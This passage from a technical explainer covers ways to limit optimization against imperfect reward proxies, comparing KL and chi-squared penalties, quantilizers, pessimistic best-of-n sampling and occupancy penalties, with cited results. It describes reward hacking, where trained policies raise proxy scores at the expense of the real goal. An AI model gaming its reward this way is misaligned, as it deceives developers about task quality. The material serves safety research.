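A threshold of 10 would only just protect the developer in the running example, whose 10,000 training plans include 10 from A, and only if the developer had thought to count A as a category. A's share would then stay at 0.1% and the error rate at about 0.14%. With 20,000 training plans, about 20 would come from A and the limit would no longer apply, even if the scorer were no better at judging them.

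A more gradual method ranks options by a cautious estimate of their value. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) analyses lower confidence bounds, which subtract from the average reward a penalty that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Suppose the penalty is one over the square root of that number. An option with an average reward of 0.90 over 10 examples gets a cautious estimate of 0.58, and one with an average of 0.80 over 1,000 examples gets 0.77. The optimizer chooses the second option.

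For a single choice among several actions with N recorded examples, the expected loss compared with the best action is at most about

√(largest density ratio / N),

ignoring logarithms. The ratio here compares always taking the best action with what the record contains. If the best action makes up 1% of 10,000 examples, the ratio is 100 and the limit is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it makes up 0.1%, the limit rises to about 0.32. The other actions don't need good coverage, because the penalty keeps their estimates low when they have few examples.

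But if the best action makes up more than half of the record, copying the most common action works much better, and its loss shrinks exponentially as N grows. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the cautious method can't be optimal in both situations unless the developer knows which one applies.

Count-based methods are designed for errors that come from having few examples, so, like uncertainty checks, they protect less against a systematic mistake such as the tax-bill shortcut. In tasks with many steps, SPIBB preserves the probability of a rarely recorded action within a given state, but well-recorded earlier choices can still make that state much more common.

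### Why a KL penalty can be weak

The KL penalty that developers often use in reinforcement learning charges little for making a very rare behaviour moderately common. Moving probability r onto a set that had probability p costs roughly

r × log(r/p)

nats when r is small but much larger than p. The table shows the more exact cost of raising a set to 1%, and compares it with the chi-squared divergence, which is (r − p)² / (p × (1 − p)).

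| Original probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 nats | 0.08 |
| 1 in a million | 0.082 nats | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 nats | 100,000 |

Making the set a million times rarer adds less than 0.14 nats to the KL divergence but multiplies the chi-squared divergence by more than a million.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as true quality plus an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. The paper proves that if the base model's proxy scores have a heavy tail, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

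Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t². A policy could add about 20 points to the average score by raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a million to 1%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.082 nats from the original policy. It could add about the same amount by raising the chance of a score above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000, with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. In the second case, the quality of the other 99.999% of responses is distributed as before, so average true quality hardly changes unless it can also take such extreme values.

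The trick fails when the scores have a light tail. If the chance of a score above t is e^−t, raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to 1% requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and aiming for even higher scores doesn't reduce that. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality and error are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the quality of the optimal policy without limit. They acknowledge that quality and error probably aren't independent in practice.

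A quantilizer has a related weakness. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the top-scoring fraction q returns to the base model's average as q shrinks towards zero. The limit on expected cost still holds for any particular q, but a very small q makes that limit much higher for almost no gain in quality.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies in practice. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token strings roughly followed a bell curve, which has a light tail. So did the larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model. The larger model's scores for random strings were less clear but still compatible with a light tail.

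Sampling gives little information about the most extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for strings that the larger model rated highly. The best string they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would require about 13 nats, and doing so would raise the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest that the errors have light tails too, but they cover only two models, and the researchers expect future sources of reward may differ.

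The theorem also shows only that harmful policies with a low KL divergence exist, and training may not find them. A developer can rule out this failure by capping the proxy score. But the KL penalty for making rare failures more common would still be small. If one plan in a million would bankrupt whoever followed it, raising the frequency of such plans to 1% would require a KL divergence of only 0.082 nats.

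### Penalizing chi-squared divergence

The chi-squared divergence depends on squared density ratios, so large ratios are expensive. When training maximizes the average score minus β times half the chi-squared divergence, the best density ratio is

w(x) = (score(x) − λ) / β, or zero if that is negative,

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio grows in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If scores lie between 0 and R, no ratio can exceed R/β + 1.

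In the earlier KL example, plans in A scored one point higher than all others, and β = 0.1 raised A's share from 0.1% to 96%. With the same β, the chi-squared penalty limits the density ratio to 11 and A's share to 1.1%. The error rate is about 0.5% instead of 38%. The two penalties use different scales, so a developer could get the larger shift from the chi-squared penalty by reducing β to about 0.001. But small changes in β have a much milder effect than under the KL penalty, since halving β can only about double the largest ratio.

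Huang and colleagues apply this penalty to best-of-n in a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which needs no further training:

1. Draw N candidates from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average weight of the candidates is 1.
3. Go through a fresh set of candidates and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Return the first candidate accepted.

In best-of-n, a larger n both widens the search and strengthens the optimization. Here β sets the strength, and extra candidates only bring the output closer to the intended distribution. About R/β candidates are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. Simulating a KL penalty the same way can take about e^(R/β) candidates. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that means about 22,000 candidates instead of 10.

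The regret, measured as before, is at most a constant times

√(C* × ε_RM²) + β × C* + ε_RM² / β.

The second term is the regret from caution, and the third is the regret from trusting the proxy too much. With C* = 10 and ε_RM = 0.01, the best β is about 0.003 and the sum is about 0.09. For best-of-n, the corresponding sum is about 0.19 even with the best number of candidates. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they illustrate the difference but can't be used to predict it. The more practical advantage is that, for a fixed β, the limit on regret doesn't increase as the developer adds candidates.

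Each cell in the table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-8,192. MMLU here means multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, and MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +0.9 / −5.6 | +5.6 / +4.1 | +12.0 / +12.1 | +12.4 / +13.1 |
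| MMLU | −0.7 / −5.6 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +21.1 / +16.2 |
| MATH | +3.4 / +3.3 | +18.4 / +15.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

The clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, where only best-of-8,192 did harm. Most of the other differences are within the margin of error, which is about 4 to 6 points for MMLU and MATH. The results also use the best β for each combination, which favours chi-squared regularization. So the evidence supports it mainly as protection against a poor proxy.

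Caution can also waste a good proxy. Hsu and colleagues found that InferenceTimePessimism often stopped improving early as the number of candidates grew. Their theory favours the exponential weighting of a KL penalty when very few responses score near the maximum, and the linear weighting of a chi-squared penalty when many do. (They call the second case heavy-tailed, which differs from the meaning in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, because their scores have an upper limit.)

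Their method, Best-of-Tails, estimates which case applies to each prompt and chooses a penalty between the two. In their tests, it reached higher true quality than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline seen with best-of-n. The estimate can be unreliable with fewer than 50 candidates, and it uses only the proxy's scores, so it can't show directly whether high-scoring responses are good.

### Limiting the frequency of states

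For an agent that acts over many steps, the penalty's effect also depends on which probabilities it compares. In the earlier example, the probability of each of the agent's 40 successive choices rose from 80% to 96%. Each choice adds only about 0.11 nats of KL divergence, but the final state becomes 1,470 times as common. A penalty on the average change in action probabilities could therefore miss most of the danger.

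*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, therefore proposes a penalty on occupancy, which is how often a policy reaches each state or takes each action there. The paper assumes that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy. Suppose we scale both to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a shift can raise the average of the remainder by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so

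true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)) / r.

If r is 0.6 and the divergence is 1, the proxy must rise by more than 0.8 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any true improvement. A rise of 1 standard deviation guarantees a true gain of about 0.33 standard deviations. The paper's theorem suggests a penalty strength of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, which is zero for a perfect proxy.

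The experiments compared chi-squared and KL penalties on action probabilities, on state occupancy, and on the occupancy of states and actions together, with five training runs for each setting. Without any penalty, training led to reward hacking (a high proxy reward at the expense of the real goal) in every environment. The paper reports that chi-squared penalties on occupancy can prevent reward hacking in realistic environments. Occupancy penalties are harder to use because a developer can read action probabilities directly from the policy but has to estimate how often the policy reaches each state. Kwa and colleagues point out that the weakness they found in KL penalties remains when the penalty is applied to occupancy.

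### What the limits cost

Limiting density ratios keeps both rare successes and rare failures from becoming common. Suppose the best kind of plan has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base model. If the ratio is capped at 10, such plans can make up at most 0.1% of those chosen, while best-of-10,000 would find one 63% of the time if the proxy scored them highest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that simply optimizing less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because doing so would restrict an agent's planning and execution everywhere.

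That paper also discusses limiting the kind of optimization, for example through myopic training. The developer makes no updates based on outcomes beyond a short time horizon, so training doesn't reward an agent for early steps whose benefits come much later. The paper cites Farquhar and colleagues (2025), who avoided multi-step reward hacking by combining myopic training with feedback on whether each step deserved approval. Myopic training leaves performance over short horizons intact, but it doesn't limit a rare exploit that earns reward in one step.

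If a developer starts with a strict limit and loosens it until problems appear, good results with q = 0.1 don't show that q = 0.001 is safe. *Embedded Agency* argues that different failures tend to appear as optimization increases, and that failures caused by an adversary are especially hard to observe when optimization is weak.

All these limits are relative to some base behaviour, so they offer little protection if that behaviour is already unsafe. If the scorer in the running example erred on 20% of the base model's plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cap the error rate at 200%, which rules nothing out. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted base distribution could come from. Even a small risk can add up over many decisions. If one base plan in a million causes a catastrophe, the same quantilizer could choose such a plan as often as once in 100,000 decisions. Over 100,000 independent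 decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe could reach 63%, compared with about 10% for the base model.
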